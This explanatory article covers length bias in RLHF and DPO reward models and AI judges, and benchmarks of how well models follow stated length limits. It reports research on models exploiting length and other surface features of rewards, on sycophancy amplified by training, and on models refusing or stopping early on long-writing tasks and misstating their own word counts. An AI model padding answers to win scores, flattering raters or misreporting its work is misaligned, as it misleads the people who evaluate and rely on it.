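# Stating response length in the prompt instead of learning it as a preference

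## How models learn to prefer long answers

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train the model further to make it an assistant. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which people or other language models read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The resulting assistants tend to write long answers, partly because of length bias, the tendency of human raters and automatic scorers to give a longer answer a higher score than a shorter one even when it is no better.

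Length bias pushes models toward padding during training, and in evaluation it can make a wordy model score higher than a terse one of equal quality. Researchers have mostly tried to reduce it by correcting the scores. Another approach is to state the desired length in the prompt ("answer in 150 words or less"), train the model to follow it, and compare models only on prompts that state a length. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how models learn to prefer long answers and how well the score corrections work.

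### From comparisons to a score

Models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A rater may weigh correctness, helpfulness, politeness and clarity together, but the data record only which answer the rater chose. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a model trained on such data may pick up a superficial pattern, such as favouring longer or more polite answers, instead of the rater's actual criteria.

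In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, ties these numbers to the verdicts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

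Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73% and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising a loss, the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, regardless of which features of the answers produce it. If the chosen answers tend to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, a small bonus for length can therefore lower the loss.

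The second stage trains the language model to write answers that score well. Developers do not let it chase the score without restraint, because the reward model is only reliable on answers somewhat like those it has seen. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage (the reference model), and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has drifted from the second. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started.

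*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed how to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, uses $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss above and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. This score acts as an implicit reward model, so length bias can enter through it too.

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate models. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model, called an AI judge, which of two answers is better. They usually report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to a baseline answer. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, works this way. *RainbowPO* (2024) says one of the benchmark's major issues is that a model can raise its win rate simply by writing more.

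### How a slight preference becomes a habit

One might expect a model to end up about as biased as its raters. The mathematics of the second stage gives a different answer. The model that exactly maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long, which are equally good and which the reference model gives equally often. If raters pick the long one 55% of the time, its score under the Bradley–Terry formula is higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. Substituting this difference into the solution gives odds of $(0.55/0.45)^{1/\beta}$ for the long answer after training. With $\beta = 1$ the model gives the long answer 55% of the time, like the raters. That share rises to about 60% with $\beta = 0.5$, about 88% with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 98% with $\beta = 0.05$.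 *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result for both RLHF and DPO, and concludes that such training vastly over-represents the majority preference.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the reference model's own bias also carries through the formula, so long answers start with an advantage if that model already tends toward them. The effect can also occur without training. If a developer draws many answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, the output shifts toward traits that raise the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this "best-of-N" selection and RLHF as two versions of the same reweighting. The paper studies flattery of the user, but its argument holds for any measurable trait.

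The preference for length is stronger on real prompts, which have countless possible answers of every length. If the score contains a small bonus $w$ per token, the solution multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{w/\beta}$ for each extra token, or by $e^{nw/\beta}$ for $n$ extra tokens. This factor keeps growing beyond the lengths the raters saw.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, with DPO on two public datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the model wrote answers twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data, and lower values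 of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit DPO score had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but that length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the score on answers the trained model wrote itself. A developer who checked for length bias on the original pairs would therefore have found almost none. Within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, answers had grown to almost twice the length of the starting model's. The researchers suspect that length is an easy feature to exploit, so the model learns it before subtler ones. These are old experiments on one small model, so the doubling is not a forecast for current systems, though the mechanism does not depend on model size.

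### What current scorers do with length

The early evidence consistently suggested that RLHF rewarded length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 model outputs with a reward model trained on the same Anthropic dialogues and found that scores rose with length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over plain fine-tuning on example answers with a reward based only on length. A good part of the apparent improvement in the first RLHF models may therefore have come from longer answers.

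The evidence from 2026 is less uniform. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent test of reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They took school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, where a solution is right or wrong whatever its length, and assembled three solutions to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a verbose correct one (477 words), which a language model produced by padding the concise one. Then they counted how often each of five reward models scored each correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model free of length bias should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions.

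None of the five did. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on AlpacaEval's general chat prompts and gives the average correlation between score and length among 64 answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct over incorrect | Picks verbose correct over incorrect | Score–length correlation, chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 |
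| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, shows the classic bias toward long answers. It cannot tell right from wrong when two solutions are of similar length, and its 84% accuracy when the correct solution is verbose comes from picking the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model scores the wrong solution higher in 19% of cases when the right one is concise, and in 44% when the right one is verbose. Fein and colleagues trace this to the training data, which the newer models' developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity, apparently overcorrecting.

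The reversal may not extend very far. Some of the drop could reflect real flaws in the solutions, since a model that pads a solution to nearly three times its length may muddle it. But Fein and colleagues removed much of the gap by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal activations, the one that best separates verbose from concise solutions. For the AllenAI model, this raised accuracy on the verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left accuracy on the concise ones almost unchanged. That is consistent with a length bias, although the direction would also capture anything else the padded solutions had in common.

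The more serious qualification is in the last column. On ordinary chat prompts, four of the five models still slightly favour the longer answer, including three that penalise length in the maths test. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, scores rise with length for all five, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. These correlations pool answers across different prompts, so they may partly reflect questions that call for longer answers. The same reward model can favour longer answers on one kind of task and shorter ones on another, which makes the bias hard to correct with one adjustment.

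AI judges differ in much the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the fair verdict was a tie. He scored each model by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The negative scores amount to a net two and six pairs out of 50, so they show at most a weak preference for shorter answers, and all five models have since been superseded. Still, a judge with a bias like that of the Llama or Gemini models would give a wordy model a large advantage. When Soumik instead cut answers off mechanically, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so length sometimes does go with quality, and a judge that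 ignored it altogether would judge poorly.

People do not always prefer longer answers either. *BiasReducer* (2026), a September paper on correcting reward models, builds a test set from public votes on chatbot answers in which voters preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

### Correcting the score

One common correction penalises length during training by replacing the score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. Park and colleagues applied this to DPO as length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), which adds $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$ to the score difference inside the logistic function, so that a pair has less effect on the model when the chosen answer is the longer one. Another common correction adjusts the win rate during evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) introduced the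 length-controlled win rate, which uses a logistic regression to predict the AI judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and then estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

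Both corrections help. At equal average length, R-DPO beat ordinary DPO by close to 20% in win rate on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. But penalising length can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a deduction of four or eight points per 100 tokens. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Neither change appeared without the deduction, so the penalty caused them. Their explanation is that a reward model favours several surface features, and when training can no longer increase the reward through length, it does so through another of these features. Fein and colleagues note a weakness in the length-controlled win rate as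 well. The regression learns one adjustment across all examples, but the effect of length can vary from prompt to prompt.

Both methods adjust the score without changing the prompt, so the prompt may still not indicate how long the answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is ill-defined for many queries.

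## The argument that length belongs in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta and New York University) argues that correcting the score does not fix the cause of the problem. Its example is the request "Give me information about Coco Gauff" (a tennis player). A few sentences, a few paragraphs or a document of several pages would all answer it. The request has no best length, although methods such as R-DPO assume that there is one for the model to learn.

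Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Many requests do not determine how long the answer should be.
2. Raters who compare a short and a long answer to such a request fall back on the length they would want themselves.
3. Training merges the choices of many raters into one score, which turns the prevailing preference into a rule for everyone.
4. Stating the length in the prompt removes the ambiguity, both for the model and for whoever judges it.

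Yuan and colleagues combine the middle two steps, remarking that ambiguity makes evaluation difficult, which in turn affects training. They add that the context often determines the right length even when the request does not. An answer that a voice assistant reads aloud should be shorter than one on a laptop screen. The application's developer knows which it will be and can add a sentence such as "The answer should be 300 words or less" to the prompt. Some developers already include vaguer instructions. For example, the system prompt of Claude 3, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, included a request for concise responses to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex questions.

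Some evidence supports the point about devices. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), some participants read a set of explanations and others heard the same ones, and nearly 65% of the listeners thought them too long. In a survey in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), people were dissatisfied with chatbot answers when they heard them, and unsuitable length was among the main complaints.

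### One score for everyone

The third step follows from the single score $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that using a single score assumes each answer has one fixed value and raters disagree only because each adds a random personal bias to it. Under this assumption, one rater's wish for a short answer counts as noise.

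Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the score. The wanted length, $\ell$, is hidden context as long as the prompt leaves it out. Stating it makes it an input, so the score changes from

$$r(x,y) \quad\text{to}\quad r\big((x,\ell),\,y\big)$$

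Suppose 70% of raters want a long answer to a request and 30% want a short one, and each rater picks their preferred length 95% of the time. The long answer then wins $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 68\%$ of comparisons. A score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ reproduces a win share of $p$.

| Prompt | Long answer wins | Learned score gap, long minus short |
|---|---|---|
| No length stated | 68% | +0.75 |
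| Long answer requested | 95% | +2.94 |
| Short answer requested | 5% | −2.94 |

The gap of 0.75 understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority. Training then amplifies it, as in the earlier example of a 55% preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the long answer over 99.9% of the time, including to the 30% who wanted the short one.

No rater in this example is biased toward length. Yet the resulting model looks length-biased, and the comparison data are the same as if every rater had a mild bias and picked the long answer 68% of the time. The two cases can be distinguished only by stating the length in the prompt. If the raters merely wanted different things, the short answer should win clearly when the prompt specifies a short answer, whereas biased raters would still give the long one some undeserved wins.

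Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The learned score is therefore not the average of the raters' scores, which here would be $0.7 \times 2.94 - 0.3 \times 2.94$, or about 1.18. Counting wins largely ignores how much is at stake for each rater. Suppose the 30% are listening on a speaker, can hardly use a long answer, and pick the short one 99.99% of the time. Their score gap is then about −9.2, and the average over all raters favours the short answer by 0.7. But the long answer still wins 66.5% of comparisons, so training favours it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Those users' feedback trains it to say less about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. This change helps the majority slightly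 and hurts the poorer students a lot.

### How far the premises hold

There is good evidence that requests often leave length open, at least in benchmarks. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o in *Contextualized Evaluations* to sort 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets. It labelled 76% as open-ended, meaning they allow several detailed answers, and 27% as closed-ended, meaning they call for a specific, concise one (a query could get more than one label). Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context. The paper lists length and level of detail among the things queries commonly leave out.

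Still, an open-ended request can narrow the range of suitable lengths. Someone who asks for an essay does not want two lines. Under the rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, raters are to judge verbosity against "the length expectations set by the prompt", which would make little sense if prompts usually set none. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, ALBM, that analyses the prompt and adjusts its scoring accordingly. The premise is more plausible in the weaker form that requests often imply a rough range of lengths but seldom a particular one.

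Raters disagree about length. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, and a disagreement could have more than one. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an underspecified task contributed to 20% and 22%. One pair concerned whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, with one answer of 356 words and another of 53.

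Multiplying these figures suggests that raters disagree at least partly over verbosity on about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These percentages could underestimate how often raters assume a length of their own, because raters who assume the same length do not disagree over it.

Zhang and colleagues also support the claim about training. They found that standard reward models preferred one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every rater's verdict and not only the majority's. One large public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called a tie.

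It is less certain that stating the length would make raters agree more often. In the nearest test, Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators follow-up questions and answers along with each query. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among AI judges and 3 to 5 among people, and the winner of a comparison between two models sometimes changed. But each query came with about nine such answers, on subjects ranging from expertise to location, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would come from stating the length.

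The argument also does little to explain why raters who know what they asked for still prefer the longer answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. These voters wrote the requests themselves, so they did not have to guess what somebody else wanted. Even so, a length advantage of one standard deviation went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model, the formatting and the wording. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would win 52% of the time instead of 50%.

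That could be bias, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may also be more complete. The same advantage in length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones, as one would expect if extra words complete a thin answer and add little to a full one. Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve in the scores of reward models, which rose steeply with length for short answers and then flattened. Neither result is decisive. The French team says that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

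Yuan and colleagues concede the point among their limitations. They write that the bias may come from "a natural human preference for longer and more detailed responses", and they call for research into the lengths people want. They also suggest that answers may grow longer because a model does more computation when it writes more tokens. If the extra computation improves the answer, a length limit could lower quality even for users who want short answers.

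The final step, that a stated length removes the ambiguity, assumes that somebody knows the right length, and users may not. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks one of their trained models for help with handwriting. Under a limit of 20 words, the model wrote a 12-word sentence saying that it would be happy to help, but gave no advice. Under a limit of 40 words it gave a few usable tips in 31 words, and with no limit it wrote 456 words. A user who asks for 20 words may not realise that useful advice needs twice that. The paper implies that the application can set the limit, but that leaves the decision to a developer who knows how the reply will be displayed and doesn't know the user.

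An upper limit also still leaves raters to choose between lengths. "300 words or less" allows an answer of 40 words and one of 290, and a preference for the longer answer can persist below the limit. The paper acknowledges that it did not test ranges such as "write 100-300 words". The version published at the EMNLP conference in 2025 adds tests of lower limits, which the 2024 version lacked.

### Control, fair comparison and the default length

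Stating the length in the prompt is attractive partly because it could make models controllable, make comparisons between them fair, and remove length bias on prompts that state no length. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The claim about control, that a model can learn to write to a stated length, depends on hardly any of the argument above, since a length limit is an ordinary instruction and a program can check it by counting words. But we can learn little about a model's length bias from how well it follows a limit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that reward models with a clear length bias did no better than chance at picking which of two answers met a limit stated in the prompt. Training on preference pairs with stated limits made the reward models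 much better at this, but worse at judging which answer had better content.

The fairness argument is that a model should not win a comparison just by writing more. Yuan and colleagues show that the length-controlled win rate does not guarantee this, since they moved one Llama 3 model's score between 23% and 29% by changing only the length they requested. In their own benchmarks, an answer over the limit loses automatically, and they conclude that stating the length removes "any potential gameability". But a model can still game the comparison by padding its answer within the limit.

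The claim of a cure is the most ambitious: a model trained on stated lengths would also stop favouring length when the prompt states none. The four-step argument does not imply this. A result from Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, shows why. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the true score gap between two answers for a user who wants length $\ell$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the reward model's estimate of a gap, and let $\hat\ell$ be the length the reward model assumes. The error in its judgement then has an upper bound with two parts:

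$$\text{error} \;\le\; \underbrace{\big|\Delta_\ell - \hat\Delta_\ell\big|}_{\text{misjudging answers at the wanted length}} + \underbrace{\big|\hat\Delta_\ell - \hat\Delta_{\hat\ell}\big|}_{\text{assuming the wrong length}}$$

Stating the length in the prompt reduces the second part to zero if the model uses that information. Training on such prompts can reduce the first part. The second part returns when a prompt states no length. In the 70/30 example, a reward model that is perfectly accurate at every stated length but defaults to "long" would be off by 2.94 + 2.94, or about 5.9, for each user who wanted a short answer.

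In the experiments, adding length limits to the training prompts did not consistently shorten answers either. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with their own method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which adds length limits to the prompts of existing preference pairs. On AlpacaEval prompts with no stated length, switching from DPO to LIFT lengthened the average answers of two Llama 2 models, from 211 to 220 words and from 218 to 242, and shortened those of two Llama 3 models, from 188 to 158 and from 308 to 285. On MT-Bench, three of the four models wrote less with LIFT than with DPO, while the fourth went from 189 words to 275.

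This mixed result is not surprising, because LIFT keeps the original pairs in the training data alongside the new ones. In the 3,200 original pairs, the chosen answer is longer in 1,894 and clearly shorter in only 1,083. The model still learns from these pairs how to respond when the prompt gives no length.

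## What counts as obeying a length instruction, and how often models do

A program can test whether a model writes to a stated length by counting the words, but the result depends on how it counts and how much credit a near miss gets. The same model can therefore look almost perfect on one benchmark and unreliable on another.

### Kinds and units of length

A prompt can set an upper limit ("200 words or less"), a lower limit ("at least 200 words"), an exact target ("exactly 200 words") or a range ("150 to 250 words"). An upper limit is easy to meet because any short enough answer does so, even an unhelpful one. An exact target is much harder because it allows only one length. Ordinary requests often don't specify how close the answer must be. Someone who asks for a 300-word story would probably accept 290 words, so a researcher who tests such requests has to choose a tolerance.

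A length instruction can specify words, characters, sentences or tokens. Most people think in words, but tokens matter more to whoever pays for the computing. *Length Value Model* (2026) points out that the number of tokens determines how many steps a model takes to write an answer. The paper adapts a word-based benchmark to count tokens, and warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so "200 tokens" is not the same amount of text for every model. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, researchers usually count characters. Sentences are easy for a reader to count, but they control length only loosely, since three sentences can hold 20 words or 120.

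Even "word" has no single definition. Take the sentence "Don't skip the well-known 20-minute warm-up." *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits text at spaces, which gives six words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses a function from NLTK, a Python library for processing language, and leaves out punctuation marks. This function splits "Don't" into "Do" and "n't", so the count is seven. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts each unbroken run of letters, digits and apostrophes. That splits the three hyphenated words and gives nine, although the paper describes its rule as covering hyphenated words. Under a six-word limit, the sentence passes by the first rule and fails by the other two.

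Such a difference seldom matters for a 300-word limit, unless the answer ends close to it. For a target of eight words, both that difference and the choice of which text to count matter a great deal. Zhan and colleagues count everything the user sees, so an answer of exactly eight words fails if the model introduces it with "Here is your answer:".

### Measures of compliance

The simplest measure is the violation rate, which *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses for upper limits. If answer $i$ has $L_i$ words and its limit is $m_i$, the violation rate over $N$ answers is

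$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{L_i > m_i\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An answer of 201 words violates a 200-word limit just as much as one of 900. This is the right measure when the limit is hard, for example because a form rejects longer text, but it doesn't show whether a model misses by a little or a lot.

For an exact target, the equivalent is to accept only answers with exactly the right number of words, as Zhan and colleagues do. *Ruler* (2024) is more lenient. It introduced the Target Length Generation task, in which each prompt contains a target from 10 words to "more than 800", and the paper scores the answers with two measures, Precise Match and Flexible Match. Both give the share of answers that fall within a set interval around the target:

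$$\text{Match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\,lb_i < L_i \le ub_i\,\}$$

Precise Match uses narrow bounds $lb_i$ and $ub_i$, and Flexible Match generally uses wider ones. For a 300-word target, Precise Match accepts answers within 20 words of the target, and Flexible Match accepts answers from just over 200 to 400 words.

The intervals are stricter at some lengths than at others. Precise Match accepts a 20-word answer when the target is 10 words, but rejects an answer that is 7% too long when the target is 300. The last target sets only a lower limit, because any answer over 800 words satisfies both measures. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of targets in the test.

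LIFEBench, the benchmark of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, measures the size of the miss instead. Its Length Deviation is the difference between the answer's length $L$ and the stated length $n$, as a fraction of the stated length:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{L-n}{n}$$

This measure is misleading when averaged. An empty answer and a 128-word answer to a 64-word target have deviations of −100% and +100%, which average to 0%, the same as if both answers had hit the target exactly. A single very long answer can also dominate the average. One of the tested models, Suri-I-ORPO, exceeded 16-word targets by an average of more than 2,000%.

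Zhang and colleagues therefore convert the deviation into a Length Score from 0 to 100. For an exact target it is

$$\mathrm{LS} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} < 0\\[2pt] 100\,e^{-2\,\mathrm{LD}} & \text{if } \mathrm{LD} \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

For an upper limit, every answer below the limit scores 100 and longer ones are scored by the second line. For a lower limit, every answer at or above it scores 100 and shorter ones are scored by the first line. The constants 5 and 2 penalize a shortfall more than an equal excess, on the grounds that users can cut surplus text more easily than they can write what is missing. That is reasonable for an essay but less so for a voice assistant, whose listeners can't skim.

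The Length Score gives partial credit for near misses, so it differs from the percentage of answers that comply. A model that exceeds every exact target by 10% never complies but still scores 82. A model that exceeds every upper limit by 5% has a violation rate of 100% and a Length Score of 90.

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) use $\max(0,\,1-|\mathrm{LD}|)$ as a training reward, which treats an answer 15% too long the same as one 15% too short. They also test their models on LongBench-Write, a benchmark for long texts that scores quality separately from length and, like LIFEBench, scores length asymmetrically.

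The table applies these measures to two answers, of 170 and 230 words, when the stated length is 200. *Ruler* has no 200-word target, so the table uses the tolerances for the nearest one, 150 words. These are 20 words either way for Precise Match and 50 for Flexible Match. The tolerances for 300 words would give the same results.

| Instruction and measure | 170 words | 230 words |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200: violation | No | Yes |
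| At most 200: Length Score | 100 | 74 |
| At least 200: Length Score | 47 | 100 |
| Exactly 200: strict count | Fails | Fails |
| Exactly 200: Precise Match | Fails | Fails |
| Exactly 200: Flexible Match | Passes | Passes |
| Exactly 200: Length Deviation | −15% | +15% |
| Exactly 200: Length Score | 47 | 74 |
| Exactly 200: LARFT reward | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For the same instruction, the 170-word answer fails Precise Match, passes Flexible Match, and gets 85% of the LARFT reward but less than half of the available Length Score. The 230-word answer exceeds an upper limit but still scores 74 out of 100. A figure for "length compliance" therefore means little unless the measure and the kind of instruction are also stated.

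### How often models comply

*Ruler* tested models in July 2024 on 2,000 questions, each with a randomly chosen target length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62% on Precise Match and 80% on Flexible Match, and GPT-4 Turbo was close behind with 61% and 77%. Small open models did much worse. Llama 3 8B scored 29% on Precise Match, and Mistral 7B scored 15%.

The gap between the two measures was widest for targets of 150 to 500 words, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 46% on Precise Match and 85% on Flexible Match. It usually wrote roughly the right amount but often missed the target by more than 20 to 50 words. *Ruler* attributes such errors partly to the mismatch between tokens and words, and notes that most models' training did not specifically reward the right length.

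LIFEBench covers a much wider range of lengths. Its 360 basic tasks consist of 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of texts of 10,000 to 15,000 words. Half the tasks are in English and half in Chinese. The benchmark gives each task ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and states each length once as an exact target, once as an upper limit and once as a lower limit, which makes 10,800 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models released between 2023 and early 2025.

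Models scored poorly on exact targets. Only three averaged a Length Score of at least 60 across the ten lengths: OpenAI's o3-mini with 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its extended thinking mode with 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. Models scored much higher on upper limits, where 25 of the 26 averaged more than 79.9. The paper reported that 16 models stayed above 80 at all ten limits, although its detailed results show 17.

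The next table gives the Length Scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini at four of the ten lengths.

| Model and instruction | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exactly | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, at most | 98.4 | 89.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, at least | 99.7 | 100 | 90.4 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, exactly | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 16.7 |
| o3-mini, at most | 99.2 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 |
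| o3-mini, at least | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 76.2 |

At 8,192 words, GPT-4o scored 100 on the upper limit and almost zero on the other two instructions. It met the upper limit by writing far fewer than 8,192 words, not because it could control its length at that scale. In a further test with an upper limit of 16,384 words, its answers averaged about 650 words, or 4% of the limit, and it again scored 100.

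Across the benchmark, 24 of the 26 models scored above 90 with an upper limit of 4,096 words, and all of them did with a limit of 8,192. A program that answered every request with the same ten words would score 100 at every limit. High compliance is therefore informative only when the limit is shorter than the answer the model would otherwise have written.

Even at tighter limits, a model can get a high Length Score while often exceeding the limit. With a limit of 128 words, GPT-4o scored 89.2, and its answers exceeded the limit by 7% on average, counting those within it as zero. These figures imply that at least a fifth of its answers were too long. If fewer had been, they would have had to exceed the limit by more to produce the same 7%, and because the score falls more slowly for larger excesses, GPT-4o would have scored higher than 89.2. An earlier version of GPT-4o had a violation rate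 of 39% on AlpacaEval-LI, the 2024 benchmark from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, which uses deliberately tight limits.

Minimum lengths show the reverse pattern. Nearly every model complied with minimums of up to 512 words, since models tend to write that much anyway. At 8,192 words, 18 of the 26 models scored below 40. Some failures were unavoidable. Gemini 2.0 Flash could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, too few for 8,192 English words. But GPT-4o could write twice as many tokens and still stopped at about a sixth of the requested length. On average, models stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the work in more than 10% of answers at this length.

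To investigate why models miss length targets, Zhang and colleagues asked them to report the word count at the end of each answer. In their examples, models that exceeded short targets reported counts that were too low, and models that fell short of long targets reported counts that were too high. GLM-4-9B reported the number in the instruction, regardless of the answer's actual length. These errors suggest that the models could not accurately count the words they had written, but they do not prove that miscounting caused the wrong lengths.

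Models that reason before answering can compensate somewhat. In a case study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode wrote a draft, counted its words and revised it. This helped only partly with short targets and failed with long ones, where the model would have had to draft and count thousands of words.

Scores also varied by task, and 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries. The long source texts seem to be partly responsible, because in a separate test 21 models followed length instructions less well as the input grew. Nearly all models did worse in Chinese, where most tended to write too much. This may be because a Chinese character generally carries less meaning than an English word, so a given number of characters leaves less room for an answer than the same number of words.

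### How wording changes compliance

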